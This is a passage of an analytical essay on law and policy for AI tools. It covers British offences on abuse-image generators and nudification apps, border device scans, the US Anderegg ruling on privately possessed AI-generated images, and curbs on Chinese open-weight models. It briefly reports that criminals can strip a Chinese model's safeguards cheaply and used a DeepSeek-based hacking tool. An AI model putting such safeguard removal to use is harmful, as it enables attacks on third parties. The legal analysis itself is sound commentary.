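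Britain was probably right not to criminalise possession of these tools. Most customers use them through a website and never possess the program, so a possession offence would apply mainly to people who have it on their own machines. Enforcing it would involve searching phones and computers, as possession offences usually do. The offence of creating a fake image already covers anyone who uses the program on a real person without consent. A gap remains when a suspect's laptop contains the program but no pictures, perhaps because he deleted them. The police may then be unable to charge him even if they are fairly sure what he did with it.

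Section 102 of the Act will let a court order a convicted offender to delete intimate images of the victim, including images that were not part of the case. Ignoring the order will carry up to five years in prison. This section was not in force in late August either. The order covers photographs and films, so it would not by itself remove the software, though a court might be able to confiscate the computer under other powers.

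Parliament went further on child abuse and applied a possession offence to text. Section 75 extends an existing ban on "paedophile manuals" to instructions for creating child sexual abuse images. In August, neither section 75 nor section 72 had a start date.

### Whether ordinary AI developers are at risk

The government says in its factsheet that section 72 "will not criminalise AI developers", because it targets offenders who optimise models for abuse images. The section contains no exemption for developers, who are instead protected by the words "made or adapted for use for". A company that trains a general-purpose image model has not made it for creating CSA images, even if some users misuse it.

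Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the Lords, had proposed a wider offence and told the House that the government had narrowed it to files "deliberately and exclusively created" for child sexual abuse. But section 72 does not contain the word "exclusively", or even "primarily", which the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention uses for hacking tools. A model adapted for both abuse images and lawful pornography could therefore still fall under the offence. That is sensible, since otherwise an offender could escape liability by adding an innocent function. However, it also means that the liability of a developer with a mixed-use product depends on how a court interprets the purpose of the work, rather than on a clear line in the statute.

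Kidron pointed out a weakness in the purpose test. If a company releases a general image model and then learns that people are making abuse images with it, the company can keep supplying the model without breaching section 72, because it did not make the model for that use. Kidron proposed a separate duty on online services to assess and address the risk that people would use them to create such material. Lord Hanson replied that this duty would duplicate the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on internet platforms, and create legal uncertainty. Lord Davies of Gower, for the Conservative opposition, supported the aim but asked what standard the assessments would have to meet and who would punish a superficial one.

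The Lords rejected Kidron's amendment by 145 votes to 121. The government's alternative was a power to bring unregulated AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act. Kidron said officials could not assure her that the power would cover generative models in general, and had described it as a policy for chatbots only. If ministers use the power that way, a company that offers an image model without a chatbot could remain outside both regimes.

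Section 99 is a greater risk for general developers, and the government's reassurance does not cover it. The test is what a reasonable person would think "having regard to all the circumstances", so a company's stated purpose does not settle the matter. Advertising would presumably count, and so might the company's conduct once it knew how people were using the product. If an owner sells a photo-editing app for removing tourists from holiday pictures, but most customers use it to undress people and he starts advertising on pornography sites, a jury could well decide that he is now supplying a nudification tool.

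A general chatbot that occasionally produces a forbidden picture fits the definition much less closely. Its owner can argue that nobody would reasonably describe it as a thing for making intimate images or, failing that, that the company took all reasonable steps. An owner who left a known and widely used loophole open would struggle to make the second argument. No reported prosecution has yet tested either argument.

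### Unlocking phones at the border

The possession of abuse images is also the basis for a new search power under section 84, in force since the Act became law. If customs officers have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is carrying a device with CSA images on it, they can require that person to unlock it and allow a scan, without a judge's approval. Before the Act, they could search a traveller's luggage for illegal pictures and make the traveller hand over a phone or laptop, but they could not make anyone unlock it.

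The government argues that abuse images used to cross the border as prints and video cassettes, which a baggage search would find, but now cross it on locked phones. It also says that many people who pose a direct risk to children travel abroad to abuse them, so the power covers departures as well as arrivals. The factsheet calls the border a "unique chokepoint", but unlike a chip factory, the border is somewhere large numbers of ordinary people have to pass through. The requirement of suspicion is therefore essential, because without it the power would apply to every traveller.

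The scan compares the files on the device with the Child Abuse Image Database, which holds millions of known files from British police investigations. It takes about 15 seconds and downloads nothing. If a file matches, the officer gets an alert but does not see the picture. Border Force then refers anyone it arrests to the police or the National Crime Agency. For an innocent traveller who complies, this is about as unintrusive as a phone search can be.

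The government acknowledges that the scan, which relies on hash matching, will miss abuse images that nobody has yet added to the database. It would not detect, for example, photographs that an abuser took and kept to himself.

AI-generated material widens this gap. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse material online, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The government's percentages imply there were 13 the year before.

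Section 84 authorises officers to scan only for images, so the scan would not detect a CSA image-generator that a traveller carried through the airport, even after section 72 comes into force. The scan could also miss pictures in an online account, because it covers only what is stored on the device. The Act creates a separate power for investigators to extract information from online accounts.

### What refusal leads to

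The scan takes 15 seconds and checks only for known abuse images. A traveller who refuses it without reasonable cause commits the offence of obstruction and can be arrested. Officers will also seize the device for what the government calls "a full forensic download", which may reveal other offences.

For most people the choice is easy, but some have good reasons to refuse. A barrister may be carrying clients' files, and a journalist may be carrying the names of confidential sources. Section 84 contains no special procedure for either. Other laws may limit what investigators can do with privileged material, and a court might accept a duty of confidence as reasonable cause, but the traveller has to decide at the desk without knowing whether these protections will apply.

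The government replies that the scan never touches the client files, so the barrister loses nothing by agreeing to it. This is a strong answer if travellers can trust the machine, but they have no way to inspect it. It is a weaker justification for the full download, which exposes far more than the scan would have. Some penalty for refusal is necessary, or every offender would refuse. But requiring a court order before the download would keep the penalty and let a judge decide how much of the device the police needed to see.

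### The border trials

Before the Act, officers tested the scan on travellers who could refuse it, and more than 80% agreed. Officers examined 44 devices with consent, and 70% of those gave "actionable intelligence", of which 33% was relevant to child protection. The police and the National Crime Agency rated the results as highly valuable.

About 31 devices yielded intelligence. If the intelligence was spread evenly, roughly ten of them yielded something relevant to child protection. Ten out of 44 is still a lot for such a serious crime. But two-thirds of the intelligence concerned something else, which is hard to reconcile with a scan that looks only for known abuse images. Officers may have examined the devices more widely during the trials, or learned other things by questioning the travellers. The government's summary does not explain this, so it is unclear how narrow the searches are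 in practice.

The figures cannot show how many travellers, or even how many suspects, carry abuse images. The government doesn't say how officers chose the people they asked. If they asked people already under suspicion, a high success rate would be unsurprising. The results also leave out people who refused, who may have included both offenders with the most to hide and innocent people who disliked the idea. Intelligence doesn't prove guilt, and although the factsheet says that the trials led to investigations and arrests, it gives no numbers for either, or for convictions.

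Even if the 44 devices had been a random sample, the margin of error would run from about 56% to 82% for the share that gave any intelligence, and from about 13% to 37% for the share relevant to child protection. The trials also relied on consent, so they are weak evidence of how people will behave now that refusal is a crime.

### Limits that the statute leaves out

Most of the safeguards that make the scan tolerable are in the factsheet, not in section 84. The section does not mention the database, the 15 seconds or the promise that officers will not see the pictures. It permits a scan with any technology the Home Secretary has approved for finding child sexual abuse images, whether or not the police already know of those images.

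A future Home Secretary could therefore replace hash matching with a classifier without asking Parliament. The gaps in the present scan would be an obvious reason to do so. But a classifier could wrongly flag a parent's pictures of a toddler in the bath, and the parent might then have to explain them to a customs officer.

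## The American ruling on private possession of AI-generated images

Britain bans possessing sexual images of children, even drawings, but American law gives such material more protection when it is kept at home. The main ruling on AI-generated images is *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, decided on 25 August 2026 by the Seventh Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. All three judges agreed that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, barred prosecutors from charging a Wisconsin man with possessing obscene AI-generated images of children in his own home.

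Prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg with four crimes: producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, transferring them to a child under sixteen, and possessing them. In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed only the possession charge. The government appealed and lost, and the other three charges still stand. No jury has decided whether Anderegg did what prosecutors allege; judges assume at this stage that the allegations are true. The statute remains in force, since the judges found it unconstitutional only as applied to these facts.

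### How the case began

American law requires platforms to report apparent CSAM when they become aware of it. In October 2023 Meta, which owns Instagram, told the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for these reports, that a user had sent images to a minor's account in a direct message. Police linked the sender's account to Anderegg, obtained a warrant and searched his home, laptop and phones.

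Before Anderegg sent that message, the police had no reason to search his laptop and no lawful way to do it. If he had kept the images to himself, they would probably never have caught him for possessing them.

Files in an online account are easier to discover. In another case before the Seventh Circuit, Dropbox had alerted the same clearinghouse that a user was storing CSAM on Dropbox's servers. The user argued that this was not a private search because the company cooperated with the clearinghouse, which the court had treated as a government body in earlier decisions. The judges were sceptical, according to Wisconsin State Public Defenders' *7th Circuit Cases for May and June* (2026). People who keep their files on their own devices at home therefore have the strongest protection, and a possession ban is also hardest to enforce there.

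### The precedents

Obscenity is a much narrower legal category than pornography. To be obscene, material taken as a whole must appeal to a "prurient" interest in sex, as judged by the average person applying community standards. It must also depict sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The First Amendment doesn't protect obscene material, so the government can generally punish people who sell it.

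*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) made an exception for the home. Police searching a man's house for evidence of illegal bookmaking found three reels of obscene film, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that a state has "no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own ..." what he may read or watch. Georgia could still prosecute whoever sold the films.

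The Supreme Court treats images of real abused children differently. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982) it held that states could ban their sale whether or not they were obscene, because making them involves abusing a child and circulating them prolongs the harm. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended this reasoning to possession at home. Police had found four photographs of adolescents in a man's house, and he relied on *Stanley* in his defense. The Court replied that Ohio was trying to protect the children in such pictures and destroy the market that gives people a reason to make them, not to control his mind.

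Cavedon (2026), a law article, concludes that people who think the criminal law should punish violations of rights can support a ban on possessing and viewing such images, but that explaining why requires "a trip to liberalism's outer limits and beyond".

In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to images that appeared to show a minor, including computer-generated ones. The Supreme Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Nobody had abused a child to make a purely virtual image, so the reasons behind *Ferber* and *Osborne* did not apply. The law also covered images that were not obscene. Congress tried again in 2003 with the statute that prosecutors used against Anderegg. The provision they relied on covers only obscene images and expressly does not require that the minor exist.

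Anderegg's case combined facts from all of these decisions. The alleged images were obscene and he kept them at home, as in *Stanley*, but they showed children, as in *Osborne*. The government conceded that the images did not depict an actual child and that it could not link them to one, so *Osborne* did not apply.

| Material kept at home | Supreme Court or appeals ruling | Can the government punish possession? |
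|---|---|---|
| Obscene films of adults | *Stanley* (1969) | No |
| Sexual images of real children, obscene or not | *Osborne* (1990) | Yes |
| Virtual images that are not obscene | *Free Speech Coalition* (2002) | No, and it cannot ban making or sharing them either |
| Obscene virtual images | *Anderegg* (2026) | No, according to the Seventh Circuit |
| Innocent photographs of real children, altered to look sexual | The Supreme Court left this open in 2002 | Probably, because they affect real children |

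Pfefferkorn (2025) observed in *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* that most of the federal AI cases known by then involved modified images of actual children. *Anderegg* would do little to help the defendants in those cases.

### The government's arguments and the answers

The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg was accused of more than keeping something at home. The 2003 statute requires a link to interstate or foreign commerce, and prosecutors planned to prove it by showing that his computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded the software from the internet. The court rejected this argument for several reasons in its full opinion, which LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces. The films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The commerce requirement exists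 mainly to give Congress the power to legislate and doesn't describe what is wrong with the conduct. The government had also admitted at the hearing that it would rely only on possession at home.

This answer is convincing because nearly every computer contains parts from another state or country, so the government's reading would leave almost nobody with the right that *Stanley* recognised. The trial judge had made the same point, writing that otherwise "*Stanley* would be a dead letter".

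The government also argued that *Stanley* covered only obscene material about adults. It cited a sentence in a 2008 Supreme Court decision saying that the government may not criminalise the mere possession of obscene material "involving adults". The appeals judges thought this sentence simply contrasted *Stanley* with *Osborne*. They read *Stanley* as depending on where the material was, not on what it showed. That reading is fair but less secure than the answer on commerce, because the Supreme Court was not thinking about images of children in 1969.

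*Stanley* does allow the government to override the right for a compelling reason. The government offered four reasons, but the Supreme Court had rejected a version of each in 2002.

Abusers groom children by showing them sexual images of other children to persuade them to take part in abuse. The judges accepted this and added that realistic images might be more dangerous than the cartoons and video games of 2002. But the Supreme Court had held that the government cannot ban material for adults just because it might reach children. A possession ban also seems to add little protection against grooming. In Anderegg's case, for example, prosecutors allege that he sent images to a minor and have charged him separately for that.

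The government argued that such images could encourage abuse by making sex with children seem normal. In 2002 the Supreme Court had asked for a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse before it would accept such a claim. That standard left room for new evidence, but the government mostly repeated its arguments from more than twenty years earlier.

The judges looked at some research themselves and found it inconclusive. A 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission found that 43.9% of possession offenders had engaged in aggravating conduct before or alongside their offence. But in 2012 the Commission had reported that, according to most research, viewing such material doesn't by itself cause people to commit sex offences. The 2021 figure can't show whether it does, since it covers convicted offenders and doesn't establish which behaviour led to the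 other. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, argue that people who see AI-generated material as fundamentally different overlook a range of risks beyond direct victimisation. Those risks are a reason to do the research, but listing them doesn't demonstrate the link the Supreme Court asked for.

The government said that banning virtual images would help it reduce trade in real ones. The Supreme Court had found this implausible in 2002 because few people would risk prosecution for abusing a child if a computer-generated image would suffice. That argument is more relevant now that AI can make realistic substitutes, but it's still unclear whether offenders accept them. Some may want a picture precisely because it shows real abuse, and neither court had evidence about how common that is.

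The government's best argument was that real CSAM is hard to tell from AI-generated images. To convict someone of possessing real CSAM, prosecutors may have to prove that the child exists, and a defendant can now plausibly say that an image came from a computer. The government also feared that police would waste time looking for children who do not exist. The Supreme Court had rejected this kind of argument in 2002, holding that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a way to suppress unlawful speech. The appeals judges had "some misgivings" about applying that holding to today's technology, but only the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions.

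A possession ban would make it easier to convict people but would do little to help police find victims. Officers who discover a realistic picture would still have to find out whether a child needs rescuing, even if the picture is illegal either way. Malcolm (2025), of the Center for Online Safety and Liberty, argues the opposite about resources, saying that a no-compromise approach to fictional material has diverted them from prosecuting material that shows real children. Both sides are describing the same shortage of investigators, which the ruling doesn't remove because somebody has to examine an image before anyone can call it fictional.

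Congress could instead make the owner prove that an image is synthetic, much as Britain makes people prove their defences to possessing an image generator. But the Supreme Court warned in 2002 that making a defendant prove his speech was lawful would raise serious constitutional difficulties. An innocent owner might also be unable to prove that an image is synthetic, particularly if he kept no record of where the file came from.

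### Two judges ask for guidance

Judge Lee, who wrote the opinion, also asked the Supreme Court for guidance on virtual CSAM "if an appropriate case should arise", in a concurrence that Judge Kolar joined. Lee recalled that two justices had foreseen the problem in 2002. Justice O'Connor warned that better technology would make it nearly impossible to enforce the ban on real material. Justice Thomas wrote that the government might then have a compelling interest in regulating a narrow category of lawful speech. Pfefferkorn points out that Thomas is the only member of the 2002 Court still serving.

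Lee also suggested, though the government had not, that the reasoning in *Osborne* might still apply if the market for AI-generated images increased demand for real ones as training material. Researchers found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset for training image generators. PACT, a child-protection group, similarly argues in its statement *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* that the models learn from existing images, so nobody creates the new ones "in a vacuum".

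The argument needs more evidence than this. Developers who collect billions of pictures from the web may gather illegal ones without creating demand for them. The same dataset also contributes to a model's pictures of mountains, which nobody would ban. The argument would be stronger with evidence that offenders seek out new abuse images to train specialised models, and that people who possess the results encourage this. Lee acknowledged that the record in Anderegg's case was too thin to judge.

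### Critics and defenders

Two commentators at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, want the Supreme Court to reconsider the law. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the justices of 2002 could not have imagined AI-generated material on today's scale, so their reasons at least warrant another look. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, argues that *Anderegg* shows the need to clarify both obscenity and child pornography law in light of generative AI.

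The Supreme Court could change the result without abandoning the 2002 decision by accepting the government's claim that *Stanley* covers only obscene material about adults. Virtual images that are not obscene would remain as protected as they are now. Revisiting the 2002 decision would be riskier, because it also protects films and novels in which teenagers have sex. The volume of images alone is not a strong reason to do either. It puts a heavy burden on the police, but most of that burden comes from images that people share, and the government can already prosecute people for sharing obscene ones.

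Pfefferkorn defended the trial court's decision on similar grounds before the appeal, arguing that prosecutors have enough other charges. The trial judge refused to extend *Stanley* to production, so someone who generates obscene images of minors at home can still be prosecuted for making them. The Seventh Circuit did not rule on production because only the possession charge was before it. In *COSL files an anti-thoughtcrime amicus brief* (2025), the Center for Online Safety and Liberty argues more from principle, opposing the criminalization of keeping "obscene" fictional content at home.

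Receiving such images can also be a crime. In 2008 the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld charges against a man who had received 20 obscene cartoons on a computer. It held that *Stanley* protected possession at home but did not stop the government from regulating the channels of commerce, according to Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography*.

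Together, these rulings leave very little conduct completely safe from prosecution. A person who has an AI-generated image on a laptop either made it or got it from someone else, and prosecutors may be able to charge either act. The possession ruling still matters at trial, because prosecutors would have to prove how the file got there, not just that it was there. That could decide the case if several people used the computer or if the file's history has disappeared.

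The effect on searches is probably smaller. Police who suspect only that a man has virtual images at home should now have trouble justifying a warrant. But if a witness has seen a realistic image on his screen, officers may reasonably suspect that it shows a real child, and a judge can authorise the search. They would learn that the picture was synthetic only after taking his laptop and looking through it, so he would lose his privacy even if he escaped the possession charge.

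### Other courts and a possible appeal

The 2008 decision doesn't directly conflict with *Anderegg*, since it concerned receiving images and the Seventh Circuit relied on that difference. A clear conflict between appeals courts would make the Supreme Court more likely to hear the case. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026) predicts that the case will reach the Court anyway. The government ordinarily had until 23 November 2026 to seek review, although a justice can extend that deadline by up to 60 days. It is unclear whether the government has sought review or an extension.

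The next test may come under state law. Wisconsin has its own possession offence for virtual images. *Illinois man charged under Wisconsin AI child porn law* (Ramirez, 2026) reports that prosecutors there used it in January 2026 to charge a 20-year-old man from Illinois, and that the defence raised constitutional concerns. According to the complaint, he used photographs as well as an AI generator. If the photographs showed real children, *Anderegg* may not help him. State courts also don't have to follow a federal appeals court's reading of the Constitution, though they often find it persuasive.

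WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026) says a Texas law could also face a constitutional test. Texas is in a different federal circuit, so federal judges there could reject the Seventh Circuit's reasoning and create a conflict between the circuits, which does not yet exist.

### From images to software

*Anderegg* concerned pictures, so any claim about how it applies to possessing software is an inference. Suppose a state made it a crime to possess Parrot, the hypothetical voice-cloning program, and police found a copy on Maria's laptop. She would cite *Stanley* and argue that what she keeps at home is her own business.

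Maria would have a weaker case than Anderegg. The Supreme Court said in *Stanley* that states could still ban the possession of drugs, firearms and stolen goods, even at home. The films in that case got extra protection in the home because they were already a form of expression. Courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech, and if they don't, *Stanley* would give her no right to keep them. The police would still need a warrant to look for them.

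Even if a court accepted that Parrot was speech, the state would be banning it to prevent fraud against people who had never seen the program, whereas Georgia wanted to protect people's minds from the effects of a film. Under the 2002 decision, the government can't ban speech merely because it may encourage someone to commit a crime. That makes sense when a reader can ignore the suggestion, but a voice-cloning program does part of the fraudster's work, so a court could reasonably treat it more like a tool than a film.

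The demand for evidence would probably still apply, at least if model weights are speech. A legislature would have to show that possession of a particular model leads to serious harm and that a narrower rule, such as a ban on fraudulent use, would not be enough. That would be difficult for a general-purpose model with millions of law-abiding users, and much easier for a model that does little except help people make a biological weapon.

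A specialised generator of child abuse images might be even easier to ban. The British government described models that reproduce the likenesses of named victims, and those affect real children in much the same way as the photographs in *Osborne*. The trial judge held that *Stanley* doesn't protect making obscene images, so even if a generator produced only images of imaginary children, an American state could argue that it was equipment for making obscene images. An American version of Britain's section 72 might therefore survive a constitutional challenge, and a person could have a right to keep the pictures at home but not the program that made them.

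Police would find a ban on possessing an AI program even harder to enforce than the ban in Anderegg's case, because the program's owner would never have to send anyone a message that a platform could report.

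## Attempts to restrict software that anyone can copy: AI models and encryption

An American can legally download a Chinese AI model and keep it at home. So far the federal government has restricted such models mainly on its own computers, which it can inspect without searching anyone's house. Some members of Congress want broader rules, and the most sweeping bill might make downloading one a crime.

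### The government's own computers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free reasoning model roughly as good as OpenAI's o1. In February three South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek's service on their computers over fears of data leaks, according to Yonhap's *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). In March the US Commerce Department banned the app from staff devices, according to press reports recorded by Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures.

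An employer's ban on staff using certain software is among the easiest use bans to enforce. The employer owns the work devices, decides what staff can install on them and usually monitors them already, so employees lose little additional privacy.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further with an order dated 24 July 2026, which it published in October. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have, though they can ask for exceptions, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order exempts national security systems but covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls those products a major tracking challenge. For example, an agency might buy a help-desk service from a firm in Ohio that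 runs a renamed DeepSeek model on its own servers. The agency's technicians would see only traffic to Ohio, so they would have to rely on the firm to tell them which model it uses.

The order concerns one company, but a bipartisan bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would keep AI from all "foreign adversaries" out of federal agencies. *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech* (Baksh and Friedman, 2025) reported the bill's launch in June 2025. It had not passed sixteen months later, when its sponsor, John Moolenaar, used the words "if passed" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

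### Italy's orders against two chatbots

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train ChatGPT, told users too little and did not check their ages. OpenAI blocked Italian visitors. The order worked because the company wanted those customers back, and four weeks later it reopened with clearer notices, an age question and a form for people who did not want it to train on their data.

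Some of those customers apparently got around the ban rather than wait for it to end. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose. The timing is consistent with the programmers using those tools, but the study can't show that they did.

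In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what data it collected. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Clearview AI gave the Dutch regulator the same answer. The Italian authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores.

By then DeepSeek had published R1's weights under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell them. The Italian order applied to DeepSeek's handling of personal data, so it didn't require anyone to delete a downloaded copy. It couldn't practically have recalled those copies either, because they run without contacting DeepSeek, whereas OpenAI can switch off ChatGPT for a whole country. Deleting the original would have stopped downloads from one page and left everyone else's copies working.

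Private copies of R1 hardly mattered for the Italian authority's purposes. Someone in Milan who runs the model on her own machine sends nothing to China, which removes most of the privacy problem that led to the order. Such copies are a serious problem if a government is worried about what the model can do, because they can do the same things as the hosted version and nobody monitors their use.

### The proposal for federal contractors

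In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Their joint report makes twelve recommendations, including these (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The recommendations have no legal force. In October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) described American policy as a mixture of purchasing rules, technical defences and support for domestic competitors. A bill that advanced in September fits that description, since it would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*).

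The chairs' report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares Chinese models with Huawei equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. The report acknowledges that a model is harder to find than a radio on a mast, because a company can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. It therefore also recommends an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

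Such a list would be worth having because it would put most of the burden on firms that have chosen to work for the government. A contractor that knowingly lied on it could owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act, and an employee who exposed the lie could collect part of the money. Investigators would mostly read business records. An honest contractor could still get the list wrong if a supplier concealed where a model came from.

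The chairs' most alarming evidence concerns a different problem, the use of Chinese models by criminals. They report that an attacker broke into several large South Korean financial institutions with a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. They add that the newest model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, can build complete software exploits on its own, and that anyone can strip its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Barring federal contractors from using Chinese models might protect the government from hidden flaws in them or from depending on a rival's technology, but it wouldn't stop criminals from using the same models in attacks. Zhipu is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may send to a company but doesn't stop them from downloading what it publishes.

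### Would Hawley's bill punish downloads?

Nine days after R1 came out, U.S. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a much broader bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. It would prohibit "the importation into the United States" of AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after enactment. Wilful violators would face the criminal penalties of American export law. *Hawley's AI bill proposes jail for downloading Chinese AI models*, an unsigned web article, concludes that a person who knowingly downloaded DeepSeek could get up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

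The stated penalties are accurate, and the bill can plausibly be read to cover downloads, but its text doesn't settle the question. It never uses the word "download", borrows its definition of "export" from existing law, and leaves "importation" undefined. Customs law mostly deals with physical goods, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that a trade agency's power over imported "articles" did not extend to files sent over the internet. But Senator Hawley's bill covers technology and intellectual property, including software, and the obvious way to import software is to download it. The Commerce Department would have had to write detailed regulations and might have exempted individuals. *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, from the senator's office, lists bans on trade, joint research and investment but doesn't mention private users.

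If downloads count as imports, the bill has some odd consequences. It does not ban possession, so people who downloaded a model before the deadline could keep it. Someone who copied it from a server in Virginia after the deadline could argue that nothing had crossed a border. A person who downloaded a renamed Chinese model from abroad, believing it was Canadian, would escape the criminal penalty but could still face a civil one, which does not require wilfulness.

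Hawley's definition of AI is the larger defect. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, point out that it extends to any software that uses computation to collect data or interact with people, which is nearly all software. Chinese engineers have contributed to PyTorch and NumPy, two free toolkits that American AI companies use constantly, so even a routine update could be an illegal import. Gupta and Reddie also doubt that the small federal teams responsible for export rules could enforce such a law.

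By June 2026, the Senate had not acted on Hawley's bill since referring it to the Judiciary Committee on the day he introduced it, according to wtfvote.us' *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. It too will expire when the current Congress ends unless somebody revives it.

### How investigators would find a download

A prosecutor under a download ban would have to prove that a particular person fetched a particular model. Several kinds of record could help.

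| Evidence | What it shows | What it misses | Who loses privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet provider's records | A customer received a lot of data from a model-sharing site | Which file it was; even the site, if the customer hid it with a VPN | Every customer whose traffic the provider logs |
| Model-sharing site's records | The file, the time and an internet address, perhaps an account | Copies from foreign sites or from friends | All the site's users, including those who download lawful models |
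| File-sharing networks | Internet addresses that exchange a known file | Private exchanges; who was at the keyboard | People who share the file, and their households |
| The person's computer | The file itself | Copies that the owner has deleted or encrypted | The owner and anyone with data on the machine |

Internet providers' records would be poor evidence of who had downloaded a banned model. A model with 32 billion parameters, each stored in four bits, takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. A provider could see that a customer had received 16 gigabytes from Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, but the encrypted connection would hide whether the file was a Chinese model, an American one or a collection of photographs. Providers would have to keep such records on every customer, and the police would still need a second source to identify what had been downloaded.

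Investigators who find a model file on a laptop must still establish whether it is a banned model. Hash matching identifies only exact copies, because changing a single number in the file changes its hash, and fine-tuning changes millions of numbers. Experts can often tell from statistical similarities that one model was derived from another, but they need the file to do this, so someone must search the machine first.

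Congress could avoid most of this by requiring Hugging Face and its American competitors to take Chinese models down. This supply ban would affect a few companies, need no information about their users and probably stop most casual downloads. Determined users could still go to a Chinese site or get a copy from a friend on a memory stick. Making downloading an offence would do little more to stop them unless the government was prepared to log everyone's traffic. Without such logging, the offence would mostly serve as an extra charge against people whose computers the police had already searched for another reason.

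### The short-lived control on closed weights

The United States has tried to control model weights by limiting exports. In July 2024 the NTIA, a technology-policy agency in the Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, though it wanted the government to keep the option for future models. In January 2025, as part of wider controls on AI chips, the Commerce Department published a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of some closed models, meaning those whose developers don't release the weights. The rule applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and largely exempted companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries.

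The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open one. This was logical, because an export control can keep weights secret but can't do much about a file that is already public. The result still looks perverse, since a developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil but could have posted them publicly without one.

The rule was never tested, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The rule would have affected privacy very little, since it applied to a few developers who guard their model weights anyway.

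### When encryption was a munition

American officials had learned from trying to restrict encryption how hard it is to control published software. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, strong encryption was on the same export list as tanks and missiles, and anyone who wanted to send it abroad needed a licence from the State Department.

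In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. It was soon on the internet and in use overseas. Customs investigators spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had broken the law on exporting weapons. In January 1996 prosecutors closed the case without charging him or explaining why. The case had caused him a great deal of worry, and investigators had recovered no copies of PGP.

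The export rules treated printed code differently from code on a disk. In 1994 the State Department told Philip Karn, an engineer, that he could export a textbook containing encryption code but would need a licence for a floppy disk with the same code on it. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book the next year. More than 70 volunteers in Europe later got around the export control on the 1997 version by scanning over 6,000 printed pages of its code and rebuilding the program, which took them about a thousand hours.

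Companies that wanted foreign customers sold them weaker software. The international version of Netscape's web browser used 40-bit keys, so an eavesdropper had to try at most 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possibilities. The American version used 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. In August 1995, a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found a 40-bit Netscape key in eight days using idle workstations. In January 1997, a Berkeley student, Ian Goldberg, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 machines. Foreign banks had little reason to buy products with such weak encryption. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods.

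### The Clipper chip

Within the United States, the government tried to allow strong encryption while keeping its own access to encrypted communications. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of it.

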